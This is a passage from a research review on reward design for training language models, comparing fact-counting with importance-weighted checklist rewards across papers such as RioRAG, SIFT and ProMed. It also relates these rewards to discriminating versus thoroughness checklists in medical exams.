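INFOGATHERER led in all four comparisons, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the model. On the legal questions, it led by 34 points with GPT-5 nano and by less than 4 with Qwen3 32B. Testing only one of these models would have given a misleading idea of how much the method helps.

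Using a language model to write the reference documents also had opposite effects in the two fields. GPT-5 nano's success rate rose from 69.3% to 74.6% in medicine but fell from 66.5% to 64.1% in law. Neither experiment involves a trained reward, so they don't show whether weighting beats counting in law. They do show why results from one model on one dataset are weak evidence for a general ranking.

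### Counting facts in long answers

Rewards for long written answers often count facts too. In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the model reads web pages and writes an answer of several paragraphs. The method, RioRAG, works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts short factual statements from each page.
2. It merges them into one checklist without duplicates.
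3. The answer's score s is the share of the checklist that it covers, with every fact counting the same.

If the answer's length l exceeds a threshold l₀, the reward shrinks:

r = s × exp[−k × ((l − l₀)/τ)^m]

where k, τ and m control how quickly it falls. This is similar in purpose to SIFT's step penalty, although it multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it.

Counting checklist facts worked well on LongFact, a set of questions from eight subject areas. The trained model covered 72.8% of the reference facts, compared with 63.2% for the best supervised method. Replacing the checklist with a single overall score from a large judge model lowered coverage to 54.7%. The method also beat supervised training at all three model sizes tested, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is reasonable evidence that the training recipe carries over.

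Removing the length penalty lowered coverage to 56.2%, even though a longer answer has more room for facts. During training without the penalty, answers grew longer while the reward barely changed, so the extra text apparently contained little that was on the checklist. But in two of the eight subject areas, technology and lifestyle, the model covered more facts without the penalty. The effect of the reward also depended on the task in Murphy and Saenz's simulated clinics, where the credit that suited one task led to too many questions in another.

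Counting facts suits long answers better than diagnosis, because a reader who asks for an explanation may want many of the facts, whereas a doctor needs enough evidence to choose a treatment. But web pages also contain trivia. Wang and colleagues did not test a checklist weighted by importance, so their results show that counting can work in this setting but not whether it works better than weighting.

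Weighted checklists for judging answers, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, are closer to SIFT's scheme. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on such a checklist made medical answers worse, but the experiment did not show whether unequal weights were better than equal ones.

The ProMed experiment by Ding and colleagues is the closest repetition of Li and colleagues' comparison. As in the SIFT result, weighting facts by importance worked better than counting them, but the gains were small. The experiment was also medical, so it doesn't test other domains.

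### Thorough students and discriminating students

Medical schools make a similar choice when they test students. In many clinical exams, a student interviews and examines an actor playing a patient while an examiner marks a checklist. The checklist can cover everything a thorough student might do, or only the items that help distinguish between competing diagnoses.

In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) found better evidence of validity for scores from the shorter, discriminating checklists than for scores from the thoroughness checklists. This fits the idea that a count of everything is a poor measure of diagnostic skill, in people as well as in models. But the evidence is about measuring skill, and a good exam score can still make a poor training reward once an agent has trained on it thousands of times.

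The discriminating lists also reward some safety checks that SIFT's weights do not. A question that separates two plausible diagnoses is useful whatever the answer, so a student can earn the mark for checking a dangerous alternative and ruling it out. SIFT gives no credit for the normal troponin result that ruled out a heart attack. The exam findings therefore support choosing facts selectively, but they favour choosing them by how well they separate the possible diagnoses more than by how strongly they confirm the right one.
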